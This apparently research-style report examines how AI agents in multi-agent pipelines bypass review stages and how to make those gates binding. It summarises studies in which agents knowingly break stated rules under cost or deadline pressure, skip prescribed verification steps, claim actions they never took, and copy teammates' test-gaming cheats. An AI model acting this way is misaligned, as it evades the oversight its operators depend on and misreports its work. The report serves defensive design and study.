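# How review stages are bypassed in multi-agent AI pipelines, and how to make them binding

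## What a review stage is and what counts as bypassing it

A multi-agent pipeline is a software system in which several AI agents each do part of a job and pass the result on, until a final step puts the work into effect. An agent here is a language model that can write text and also use tools to edit files, run programs or call outside services. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* describes an agent as a model with tools and instructions, which are written guidelines for how it should behave. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* lists customer support and coding as two especially promising uses for agents.

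Language models make mistakes, and outsiders can sometimes mislead them, so pipeline builders often add a review stage, in which one agent checks another's work. Even when the design includes this stage, it may not run on every change, and changes that fail it may still be released. Releasing work without the review it needed counts as bypassing the stage, whether the cause is an error, a design choice or an attack.

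### A pipeline with four agents

Suppose an online shop uses four agents to change its software, and a manager asks for a feature that lets customers correct a delivery address after ordering. The planner turns the request into a list of tasks. The coder edits the files and produces a new version of the program. The reviewer reads that version, runs the tests and returns a verdict of pass, fail, or pass once a named condition holds (such as "pass once the address form has a test of its own"). The releaser then merges the version by copying the new code into the main code that the shop's servers run. Merging is the release step here, but in other pipelines it might be sending a message or making a payment.

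Agents pass work to each other through handoffs, which are messages, summaries or files. An agent often knows only what its handoff contains. If the reviewer writes two pages and the releaser receives a one-line summary, the condition attached to the verdict can be lost. Microsoft lists breakdowns in communication between agents among the failures new to agentic systems.

Two more parts complete the picture. The orchestrator decides which agent runs next. The gate blocks the merge until the required verdict exists. A pipeline can easily have an orchestrator and no gate: the order planner, coder, reviewer, releaser then holds only as long as the orchestrator keeps to it, and the releaser merges whatever arrives. The rule "merge nothing without a review" can sit in an agent's instructions, where it is a request to the model, or in the merge tool, where ordinary code tests it and refuses. (Anthropic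 uses "gate" more broadly, for a programmed check on any intermediate step.)

### The gate property

A pipeline with a working gate satisfies the following rule, the gate property: for every version the pipeline releases, an authorised reviewer other than its author passed that exact version beforehand. As a formula over events:

Release(x, t) ⇒ there are r and s such that Pass(r, x, s) ∧ s < t ∧ Authorised(r, x, s) ∧ r ∉ Authors(x)

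Release(x, t) means version x takes effect at time t. Pass(r, x, s) means r gives x a passing verdict at time s. Authorised(r, x, s) means r has the right to review x at time s, and Authors(x) is the set of everyone who wrote any part of x. The rule must hold for every x and t, so a single bad release breaks it. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a safety property.

Each part of the formula can fail separately. Say the coder finishes version 1 at 10:00. If the orchestrator calls the releaser at 10:05 and never calls the reviewer, no Pass event exists. If the releaser merges at 10:05 and the reviewer passes version 1 at 10:20, every event exists but in the wrong order, and a log that shows only "version 1: passed" will look normal.

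It is easy to lose track of which version was approved. The reviewer passes version 1 at 10:10, the coder tidies up a label at 10:12, and at 10:15 the releaser merges version 2, which is still called "the address change". The research pipeline in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) leaves revisions unreviewed by design. One model solves a problem, a second accepts or rejects the solution with a written critique, and after a rejection the first model revises once. That revision becomes the final answer without a second review. This does no harm in a study that compares reviewers, but in the shop's pipeline the same loop would ship every repaired version unreviewed.

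A review lacks authority when the verdict comes from a party that isn't entitled to give it. For example, the planner might write "reviewed and approved" in a handoff, and the releaser might treat that as a verdict. A review can also lose its independence if the reviewer finds a bug, fixes it and passes the result, because the reviewer has then approved its own work and nobody else has checked the fix.

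Finally, work may be released on a verdict that isn't a pass, such as a fail that the releaser overlooks, a conditional pass whose condition nobody met, or an empty reply. The experiment just described counts empty or unreadable reviews as acceptances and flags them. A system fails open if it lets work through when a verdict is missing or unreadable, and fails closed if it stops the work. Only failing closed is compatible with the gate property.

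The formula only requires a pass at some earlier time, so it still holds if the reviewer passes version 1 at 10:10, notices a mistake and withdraws the pass at 10:12, and the releaser merges at 10:15. A builder may want to close this gap by also requiring that nobody withdrew the verdict between s and t.

### Skipped, not binding, or wrong

A bad change can reach the shop's customers in three ways: the review never runs, the merge goes ahead despite the reviewer's objection, or the reviewer mistakenly approves the change. The gate property rules out the first two. It doesn't prevent the third, because the formula doesn't require the reviewer's verdict to be correct.

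This report covers reviews that are skipped or not binding. It does not cover how well reviewers judge, which is a problem with largely different remedies. Using a better model as the reviewer doesn't help when a change never reaches it, and a gate that enforces every verdict will also enforce the bad ones.

Existing lists of agent failures categorize them differently from this report, which makes their counts hard to reuse. According to *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of multi-agent proof search, the MAST taxonomy of multi-agent failures (Cemri et al., 2025) has one category for "no or incomplete verification" and another for "incorrect verification". The first category combines checks that never happened with checks that were shallow. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses a similar list, in which incomplete verification means partial checking,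 such as confirming that a program runs but not that it does what the user asked. Under the gate property, a shallow review that ends in a real verdict counts as a review, though a poor one, while a report of a review that nobody carried out counts as a skipped review.

Reviews that run without being binding appear in the literature under other names. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) traces failures in multi-round discussions between models to premature consensus and ignored corrections as well as to bad reasoning. An ignored correction is similar to a fail verdict that the releaser never acts on, although these discussions had no release step to block.

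A check that runs but misses a fault has not been bypassed. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes moving thousands of the company's code repositories to newer build and packaging tools. In the packaging campaign, each migration had to list the packages of ready-made code that an application uses, but a package's name often differs from the name that appears in the application's own code. An application with the wrong package listed still built and passed the pipeline's automatic checks, which could not detect the error. It failed only when the team that owned the code ran it.

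### Older ideas behind the gate

Computer security researchers worked out most of what a gate needs decades before language models existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user who already has legitimate access. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach any data, device or other program against a list of what the program's user may do. In the shop, the agents correspond to the users, the main code is what needs protecting, and merging is the privilege to be controlled.

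Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to always run, and to be small enough to analyze and test completely. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), equates the last requirement with being able to prove that the mechanism is correct.

All three requirements apply to a review gate. A gate is not tamper-proof if the coder can edit the settings file that lists the required checks. It does not always run if urgent fixes can skip it. Anderson held that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements too. So if the planner can skip review by marking a change "urgent", the planner is part of the gate. The size requirement counts against using a language model as the gate, because nobody can test a large model completely. A model can still review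 the code, which takes judgement, while a short ordinary program checks whether a pass exists for version 2.

The study also applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer then in use, which ran the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for routine jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check off, so the check did not always run. The operating system as a whole did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify at the time, and testers had repeatedly broken into it. A pipeline is in much the same position if its orchestrator can use its own all-powerful account to merge changes.

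*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, three of which matter most here. One of these, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in the meantime. An "approved" label that stays on the address change after the coder edits it is a remembered result of this kind.

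Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses by default and permits only under specified conditions. A bug in such a system tends to block something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a bug in a system that permits by default lets something through, and in normal use nobody may ever notice. Their principle of separation of privilege works like a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys held by different people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. They credited this observation to Roger Needham, and they offered all eight of their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

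Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that separation of privilege had become a staple of security practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". If pipeline builders have inherited those habits, many designs probably include a second agent as reviewer, but fewer check every route to the release step.

Businesses use a version of the two-key rule too. David Clark and David Wilson, in their 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that companies care less about secrecy than about preventing fraud and error, and that separation of duties is one of their main tools. A company that buys supplies has different people authorise the order, record the delivery and approve the payment, so that one dishonest employee cannot pay for goods that never came. In the gate property, separation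 of duties keeps authors from passing their own work. Clark and Wilson conceded that the method fails when employees collude. It can fail more easily with agents, because two agents with different names may run under one account, which makes them a single party.

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of the kinds of flaw that make software vulnerable, now lists this problem as *CWE-841*. The entry covers products that require a user to take several steps in order but don't enforce this, so an attacker can skip a step or change the sequence. Its sample code is a file server that should require a login before anything else. The server checks the login when someone asks to download a file, but not when someone asks for a list of files. In most bypasses, likewise, one route has a sound check and another has none.

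MITRE separates CWE-841 from CWE-696, in which the product itself performs its actions in the wrong order. In a pipeline, an orchestrator that calls the releaser before the reviewer has the CWE-696 fault. CWE-841 applies to a merge tool that accepts a request from any agent at any time without checking for a review verdict, and fixing the orchestrator will not fix that tool.

### When the orchestrator is a program and when it is a model

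An orchestrator can be a program or a model. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, where prewritten code determines the path, from agents, where the model directs its own process. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) gives a sharper test for program control, which is that the same tools run in the same order every time if the inputs, settings and system state are the same. Under model control, the order can differ from run to run.

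*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a required check may not run when a language model is the orchestrator. The model samples its output from a probability distribution, and "what happens next" is one of those outputs. The builder can ask for the check in the prompt, but whether it runs is still a matter of probability. The paper points to agents that report a problem solved before the verifying program has run.

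Small error rates add up. If a model calls the reviewer on 99% of changes, independently each time, the chance that 100 changes all get reviewed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9%, it is about 90%. A better model raises these figures but never provides the guarantee that ordinary code does. That guarantee is only that the computer will do what the programmer wrote, which may include a branch that skips the reviewer.

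Program control seems to reduce quality very little when the stages are known in advance. Lwin and Kumar translated old COBOL programs into Python with three different models, keeping the prompts, tools and test programs the same and changing only whether a program or the model controlled the order of steps. Accuracy was between 0.958 and 0.969 in all six combinations. Model control produced fully working programs in 91% to 94% of runs, compared with 87% to 91% for program control, but program control used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. These figures do not count skipped checks. Qi and colleagues accept model control for exploratory work with no known structure, such as open-ended research.

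Bloomberg's pipeline is a large working example of program control. A program classifies each repository, assembles the prompt, calls the model to make the change, and checks the result. If a check fails, it calls the model again, up to three times. As models improved, the engineers had the model do more of the writing of changes, but they never had it verify them. The teams that own the code decided what to merge. They merged 729 of 2,333 proposed changes, and most of the rest received no decision. The pipeline fails closed, so changes without a decision stayed unmerged, which left a long queue.

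Program control over the order of steps is still not enough to make a gate. If the shop's coder has a tool that can merge, it can merge in the middle of its own turn, before the orchestrating program calls the reviewer. In the packaging campaign, Corchero and colleagues restricted the model to a fixed set of tools, with no network access and no way out of the repository's directory. Conversely, if the merge tool refuses every version that lacks a pass, a model can choose the order of work freely, and sometimes fail to call the reviewer, without bypassing review.

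## Agents that leave out required checks

If the merge tool accepts unreviewed versions, review depends on an agent following its instructions. As Qi and colleagues point out for orchestrators, such instructions make review likely but not certain. The likelihood depends on the model and on the rest of the prompt and conversation.

### What 99% compliance amounts to

If the shop's orchestrator calls the reviewer on each change with probability 0.99, an average of 10 in every 1,000 changes go unreviewed. Across 100 independent changes, there is a 63% chance that at least one goes unreviewed. If every change needs five separate checks, and the orchestrator calls each one independently with probability 0.99, about 5% of changes miss at least one check.

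If the shop's owner wants a 95% chance that 1,000 changes in a row all get a review, p must be at least 0.95^(1/1000), or about 0.99995, which allows one omission in roughly 19,500 changes. A rate that low is hard to confirm by testing. After 300 test runs without an omission, a builder can be 95% confident only that the omission rate is below 1%. Confirming a rate of one in 19,500 would take about 58,000 runs without an omission, and the builder would have to start over after changing the model or rewording the prompt.

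Real omissions are probably not independent. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 changes are marked "urgent", and the orchestrator calls the reviewer on 80% of those and on all the others. Average compliance is still 99% and the expected number of omissions is still 10, but all 10 are urgent changes, which somebody probably wrote in a hurry. A test on ordinary changes would show no omissions. Builders therefore need to know which conditions lower p, as well as its average.

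### Competing instructions and pressure to finish

A review takes time and money, and the prompt that requires it may also instruct the agent to save both. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, built this conflict into a purchasing task. Each of twelve language models played "Penny", a purchasing chatbot in a simulated company's Slack workspace, with instructions to mind costs and delivery times. The prompt also included an environmental regulation requiring purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The bot had to buy toner cartridges from one of five suppliers. Three uncertified suppliers charged $2,800 to $3,100 and delivered within three days. Two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800 and took at least a week. A model complied if it chose either certified supplier.

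When the rule was stated as a plain requirement, with no mention of a penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the researchers added that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B's from 100% to 48%, while five other models stayed at 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they saw the fine as a price. Managers' demands to save money, news of how other agents had fared in audits, and employees pleading a deadline also caused many violations. Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance.

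In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning and broke it anyway. If agents that skip reviews behave similarly, repeating the instruction in capital letters won't help much. The percentages don't apply to review stages, because the rule concerned a choice of supplier and the certified suppliers were worse on price, quality and speed.

In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how pressure affects teams of agents. Their benchmark, MAC-Bench, is based on laws and technical standards, including the EU's data protection regulation and MITRE's list of weaknesses. One model extracted 847 rules that a program can check. Other models turned these rules into 4,128 scenarios in which breaking a rule makes the task easier to finish. They also built a mock company for the agents to work in, with databases, online services and files.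 A logger recorded every action, and an auditor compared the log with the rules that applied. Every agent's prompt included a "Compliance Charter".

The benchmark's compliance rate is one minus the average share of applicable rules that the agents broke, weighted by severity, so a rate of 35% doesn't mean that 35% of runs broke no rules. With neutral requests, the six models in one comparison scored between 94% and 99%. Requests that appeared to come from a senior executive lowered the average by 48.8 percentage points, and requests with a tight deadline lowered it by 34.7 points. GPT-5's rate fell from 99.1% to 40.2% with the executive requests and to 62.5% with the deadline requests.

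Under both kinds of pressure at once, GPT-5 completed 98.2% of its tasks but had a compliance rate of 35.2%, and none of the 12 models in that test exceeded 52.1% compliance. Compliance was especially low for rules about deploying and running software, which is the kind of work the shop's pipeline does. It ranged from 10% to 35% in the five models that Zhao and colleagues broke down by domain. All these models are about a year old or older, and newer ones may comply more often.

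How a team divides its work also seems to matter. With GPT-4o in every role and under the same pressure, a single agent that wrote out its reasoning before each action had a compliance rate of 72.1%. A hierarchical team in the AutoGen framework, where a coordinator hands out subtasks, had a rate of 38.5%, although it completed more tasks (96.8% against 88.5%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that responsibility gets diluted, so an agent that only has to write a database query doesn't consider whether anyone should run it. The experiment can't isolate this cause, because the frameworks differ in many other ways. But the number of agents is probably not the whole explanation, since ChatDev, a framework in which several agents debate each decision, had a compliance rate of 70.3%.

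### Correct answers without the checks

Agents also leave out steps when nobody is pressuring them. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested four open-weight models on written business procedures from an existing benchmark, such as classifying dangerous goods and vetting a company before doing business with it. Each procedure specified which tools to use. In one condition, the prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server gave the model one step at a time and released the next only after the model had reported a result for the current one. The text of the procedures was the same in both conditions. The experiment ran to 15,475 trials in 13 domains, and the main results pool 12 of those domains.

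Schabert and Peters called a correct answer "ungrounded" if the model had used fewer than half of the tools expected for the task. With the whole procedure in the prompt, 31% to 49% of correct answers in company vetting, the worst domain, were ungrounded, depending on the model. The paper describes these answers as reached without any of the prescribed verification tools, though its measure would also count a run that used a few of them. Across all 12 domains pooled, ungrounded answers made up 2.1% to 4.5% of all trials, including those with wrong answers. One-step delivery reduced this share to 0.2% to 0.3%.

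| Model | Company vetting: ungrounded share of correct answers, whole procedure in prompt | The same, one step at a time | 12 domains: ungrounded share of all trials, whole procedure in prompt | The same, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 22 of 50 (44%) | 3 of 39 (8%) | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36 of 73 (49%) | 0 of 35 | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| GLM 5 | 20 of 65 (31%) | 0 of 50 | 2.1% | 0.2% |
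| Kimi K2.5 | 34 of 71 (48%) | 0 of 54 | 2.3% | 0.2% |

None of these columns gives the rate at which the models skipped steps, because an answer counts as ungrounded only if it is also correct. When wrong answers are included, the models used fewer than half of the expected tools in 5.5% (Kimi) to 24.1% (Ministral) of trials with the whole procedure in the prompt, and in 1.1% to 5.3% of trials with one step at a time. Most of these runs ended in a wrong answer, which somebody might notice, and the rest ended in the ungrounded answers, which look fine.

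Ministral, by far the smallest of the four, gained the most from the change. Schabert and Peters conclude that it could carry out individual steps but couldn't reconstruct a long procedure from its prompt. This result is the best evidence here that long instructions cause omissions, and it applies mainly to small models.

More exact wording improved accuracy but didn't stop the shortcuts. In a side experiment with DeepSeek, the researchers rewrote informal procedures with explicit "MUST" rules, named tools and decision thresholds. Accuracy rose from about 61% to 83%. The share of correct answers that were ungrounded also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the fuller text let the model infer answers without calling the tools.

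With one-step delivery, the three larger models gave fewer correct answers overall, with drops of 2.5 percentage points for DeepSeek, 3.8 for Kimi and 4.7 for GLM. Ministral's gain of 2.3 points was within the margin of error. Much of the loss was in correct answers that the models had previously reached through shortcuts. In company vetting, DeepSeek's correct answers fell from 73 to 35 out of 90, but the ones backed by tool use hardly changed (37 before, 35 after). When only tool-backed answers count, Ministral improved from 61.0% to 67.5% across the 12 domains, GLM lost 2.9 points, and the other two showed no clear change. Accuracy fell most on procedures with many branches, because a model that sees only one step can't look ahead. In video classification, tool-backed accuracy fell by 21.6 points on average. One-step runs also cost two to three times as much.

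The improvement in following procedures depends partly on the threshold for counting a run as compliant. If a run must use every expected tool, delivering one step at a time makes GLM and Kimi slightly worse (from 87% to 84% and from 89% to 83%). Schabert and Peters couldn't settle which measure is fairer, because the benchmark doesn't list the tools each task actually requires. Their server also moves to the next step when the model reports a result, so a model can still report a step it never carried out.

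### Why final answers hide omissions

A check changes the result only when there is a fault to catch. If 5% of the shop's unreviewed changes contain a fault, 10 skipped reviews lead to an average of 0.5 faulty releases. The other changes work as intended, and a test of the finished program can't distinguish them from changes that passed review. The better the coder, the less often a skipped review affects the product. Zhao and colleagues call this "omission blindness": a test that checks only outputs can't detect that an agent skipped encryption or never asked for consent.

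An agent that skips required checks can even score higher on final answers than one that does them. Schabert and Peters dropped one domain, warehouse inspection, because the benchmark's barcode tool gave the wrong result in 41% of cases. Given the full prompt, DeepSeek ignored the tools, read the answer from the task data and scored 57%. It scored 45% when it was given one step at a time and used the tools as instructed. Anyone comparing only the scores would have chosen the full prompt and missed the broken tool.

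Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked at how agents reached results that a benchmark had marked as successes. They used τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under written company policies. Three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) attempted each task four times. GPT-5 then acted as judge and read the full transcripts, including its own. A success counted only if the run also passed six tests:

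- The agent's actions complied with policy.
- It described the policy correctly.
- It reported data correctly.
- Its claims about what it had done matched its actions.
- It respected the customer's wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

Each test scored 0 or 1, and the researchers multiplied the scores, so that one failure cancelled the success.

By this standard, 27% to 78% of the successes were "corrupt", depending on the model and the domain. Excluding these lowered GPT-5's success rate on the shop tasks from 79% to 58%, Kimi's from 61% to 27%, and Mistral's from 68% to 16%, which moved Mistral from ahead of Kimi to behind it. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them.

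These percentages overstate how often agents omit a step, because misquoting a refund rule counts as much as ignoring it. Of GPT-5's errors in the airline cases, 35% were actions that broke policy and 19% were mismatches between its claims and its actions. Cao and colleagues report that GPT-5 repeatedly promised the customer something and never made the tool call. In the shop's pipeline, the equivalent would be an agent promising a review in its handoff and the orchestrator never starting it.

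*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) measures omissions more directly. It turns a written manual into tests on the sequence of an agent's tool calls, for example that the agent must check the inventory before it sends a warehouse worker to fetch an item. A language model writes the tests and, separately, a formal description of the procedure. A solver, a program that looks for cases satisfying a set of logical conditions, then searches for sequences of calls that the tests accept and the description rejects, or the reverse. Each disagreement leads to a repair or goes to a person. This process produced 285 tasks in six domains, and each of six models attempted every task five times.

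No model came close to full compliance. Of the 10,895 tests that the agents failed, 76% failed because a call was missing, either one that the manual required or one that had to come before or after another. One run can fail several tests, so this figure doesn't give the share of runs with an omission. A call with the wrong details also counts as missing, which fits the gate property that a review of version 1 doesn't count as a review of version 2.

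Weaker models often changed a record before looking anything up. Longer manuals did not make the tasks harder, and a short manual does not ensure that an agent will follow it. All the models did worse on three customer-service manuals of 1,158 to 3,715 words than in the other domains, one of which had a 16,644-word manual on airline cabin safety. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the customer-service tools, which were fewer but harder to use correctly.

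### Verification failures in teams of agents

One-step delivery, the τ-bench analysis and MANTRA all concern agents that work alone. The largest collection of failures in multi-agent systems is the dataset behind the MAST taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025). Six experts read 150 logs from five agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. A language model then used these types to label 1,642 logs from seven frameworks, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample.

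Three of the 14 types concern verification. Premature termination, where the team stops too early, accounts for 6.2% of failures, "no or incomplete verification" for 8.2%, and "incorrect verification" for 9.1%. The percentages for all the types add up to 100, so they are shares of the labelled failures, not of runs. The 8.2% includes shallow checks as well as missing ones. For example, one team wrote a chess program and confirmed that it compiled, but never tested it against the rules of chess.

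ChatDev simulates a software company, with agents as its executives. The chief product officer sometimes skipped a required check by ending a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the last word, which contributed to a 9.4% rise in task success with the same underlying model. They infer that many failures come from system design, and they expect that better models alone won't remove them.

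The data can't test that expectation because most of the logs come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and smaller models of the same period or earlier, all far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the MAST labels to somewhat newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Verification was still a weak point, but this label covers wrong verdicts, not missing ones.

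### Cheating that spreads between agents

The 63% figure is based on the assumption that one omission doesn't make the next more likely, which may not hold when agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that no correct program could pass it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Writing code to satisfy the faulty test anyway counted as cheating. In most experiments, agents could open a shared file containing their teammates' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check.

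Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. These figures are for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but accepted cheats affected all the OpenAI models in the study. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Describing the check was enough to cause some cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who got an empty file and were not told this.

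In one experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code replaced the automatic check and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent saw each cheat, nearly always labeled "rejected", and still cheated in 59 of the 172 cases.

In these experiments the checks ran, but the automatic one passed the cheats because its test was faulty, so these are cases of a wrong verdict rather than a skipped review. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task. The 94% is therefore not an estimate of how many agents would skip a review after watching a teammate skip one.

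A fail verdict stops one version, but the reviewer experiment suggests that it may not discourage the next agent from trying the same thing. The gate therefore has to test every version, including those that arrive just after a rejection. It is also plausible, though untested, that agents treat an unreviewed merge in a shared log as permission to skip reviews themselves. Omissions would then come in runs, and a low omission rate measured on isolated agents would be misleading about agents that share a log.

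If so, it may help to start each change with a fresh agent. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

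## Pipelines that skip review to save time and money

Agents sometimes skip a review by accident, but a builder may also choose to exempt some changes from review, usually to save time and money. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured several common ways of using language models to check another model's output. In the worst cases, a check raised the cost of a task 53-fold and the waiting time 29-fold.

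Skipping review on purpose is still a bypass, but it may be a sensible choice, depending on which changes go without.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a change contains a defect, d the chance that the reviewer catches a defect that is there, L the average loss when a defect reaches customers, and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss per change is p × L. With a review, the shop pays c, and it still suffers from the defects that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The review is the cheaper option when

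c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L, which simplifies to p × d × L > c.

The following numbers are illustrative. If p = 2%, d = 80%, L = $500 and c = $5, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8, so the shop should review. If p is 0.5%, a review prevents an expected loss of $2, so the shop should skip it. The break-even point is p = 1.25%.

For the rule to work, c has to include the cost of delays and false alarms as well as the price of running the reviewer. A weak reviewer also makes skipping review look attractive. If d were 40%, reviewing the riskier changes would prevent only $4 of losses per change, and the shop would skip those reviews under the rule, although it might do better to find another reviewer.

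### Learning which stages to skip

Ordinary logs don't contain the information needed to apply this rule. If every change is reviewed, the logs show how changes turned out with review, but not how they would have turned out without it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Skip*, prove a version of this point and get the missing data by experiment. Their workflow has a planner, two executors that each attempt the task, a verifier and a summarizer. They ran each task once in full and again with a single stage removed. They counted an omission as safe if the final answer scored at least as well as the full workflow's.

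For each kind of omission, they then fitted a simple statistical model that predicts from the work so far whether the omission is safe. The pipeline skips a stage only if the prediction clears a threshold, which they set so that no permitted skip made a result worse in a separate set of runs. For some tasks, a fixed condition, called a guard, must also hold. In programming tasks, for example, the pipeline can skip the verifier only if both executors' programs pass the visible tests. If it can't skip the verifier, it runs the verifier and then checks whether it can skip the summarizer. The pipeline fails closed by running the full workflow if neither skip is acceptable.

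With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the method saved between 8.6% and 31.2% of tokens in six settings, and average accuracy didn't fall in any of them. One task came out worse, a multiple-choice virology question on which both executors picked the same wrong option and the verifier would have corrected them. With Mistral-7B, no task came out worse. Asking the model itself whether a stage was needed made at least one task worse in each of the 12 settings.

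The guard mattered in one set of 100 programming tasks. Skipping the verifier every time lowered the pass rate from 63% to 61%, because both executors had written the same faulty code in two tasks. The guard blocked those two skips. The reported saving of 31.2% comes from this set and looks too high. Skipping the verifier wherever the guard allowed it saved 12.9%, and skipping the summarizer on all 100 tasks saved 17.0%. Since the method skips at most one stage per task, it should save no more than about 30%.

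The results are also weak evidence about rare failures. When none of 100 tasks gets a worse result, the true rate of worse results could still be as high as 3.7%. The method counts every wrong answer equally, so it does not use L. In a test with the larger Qwen2.5-14B, skipping the verifier on every multiple-choice question raised accuracy from 82% to 83% but made three answers worse. That is a good trade in an exam, but it might be a bad one for the shop if one of the three were a fault in the payment page.

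### Where to put a limited number of checks

A builder who can run only a few checks has to decide which stages get them. Ro and colleagues' system, Sherlock, bases this decision on tests in which the researchers deliberately introduced faults into more than 100 workflows. They altered one stage at a time by changing its instructions, removing some of the context it received or replacing its output. They matched the mix of faults to the frequencies that Cemri and colleagues had found in real logs. They then ran the rest of the workflow and measured how much worse the final result was.

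Faults in the last stage did the most damage, because no later stage could correct them. Faults in the first stage did the second most, because a misread request affects everything that follows. Among the middle stages, those that combined the most inputs were the most vulnerable. Sherlock therefore places its first verifier on the last stage, its second on the first stage, and any others on the middle stages with the most inputs. A separate model picks the type of verifier for each stage by comparing the expected gain in accuracy with the cost, much as the break-even rule does. Accuracy was on average 18.3% higher than without verifiers.

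Sherlock also saves time by starting the next stages before a verifier has finished. If the verifier changes the output, Sherlock discards the work that depended on it and runs those stages again. For some tasks, it keeps the later work if the old and new outputs are similar enough. For code and mathematics, it reruns the later stages after any change, because the similarity measures tested were no better than chance on those tasks.

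This works only for steps that a pipeline can undo. The shop can throw away a draft, but it can't take back a payment or an email, so the release step has to wait for every verifier. Because of this wait, running ahead shortened the average time to a fully verified result by only 22% to 49%, compared with 51% to 63% for an unverified one.

Checking only at the end can also miss errors, because they become harder to find as agents rework each other's output. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied a four-agent pipeline that writes reports from company accounts. In its example, a researcher agent gives a company's costs as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. An analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%, and a writer attributes the rise to supply chains. The reviewer checks the report for consistency but never sees the accounts, so it approves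 the report with the error in it.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output. GPT-4o, without access to the accounts, flagged 72.0% of them at the first stage but only 50.9% in the final report. If d in the illustrative example took these values, with p = 2% and L = $500, an early check would prevent an expected loss of $7.20. A late check would prevent $5.09, barely more than the $5 cost of a check.

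In another experiment, a program checked the figures against reference values. With no check, 60.7% of the planted errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% with a check at the end and 16.2% with a check at every handoff. The first handoff check caught 75.4% of the errors, and the third caught 10.7%.

These numbers exaggerate the advantage of checking early. The check at the end could detect errors, but nothing in the pipeline could correct them afterward, so detected errors still counted as surviving. A gate would have stopped the report. The third handoff check also had fewer errors to detect, because only about a quarter of the planted errors remained in the text. When the researchers ran a similar program on an unchecked pipeline, it detected 67.1% of the errors in the final report, down from 91.9% at the first stage.

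An early check is valuable mainly because it catches mistakes while they are easy to see and fix. It can't replace the final review, because the version to be released doesn't exist yet when the early one runs.

### Automatic approval at Meta and PyTorch

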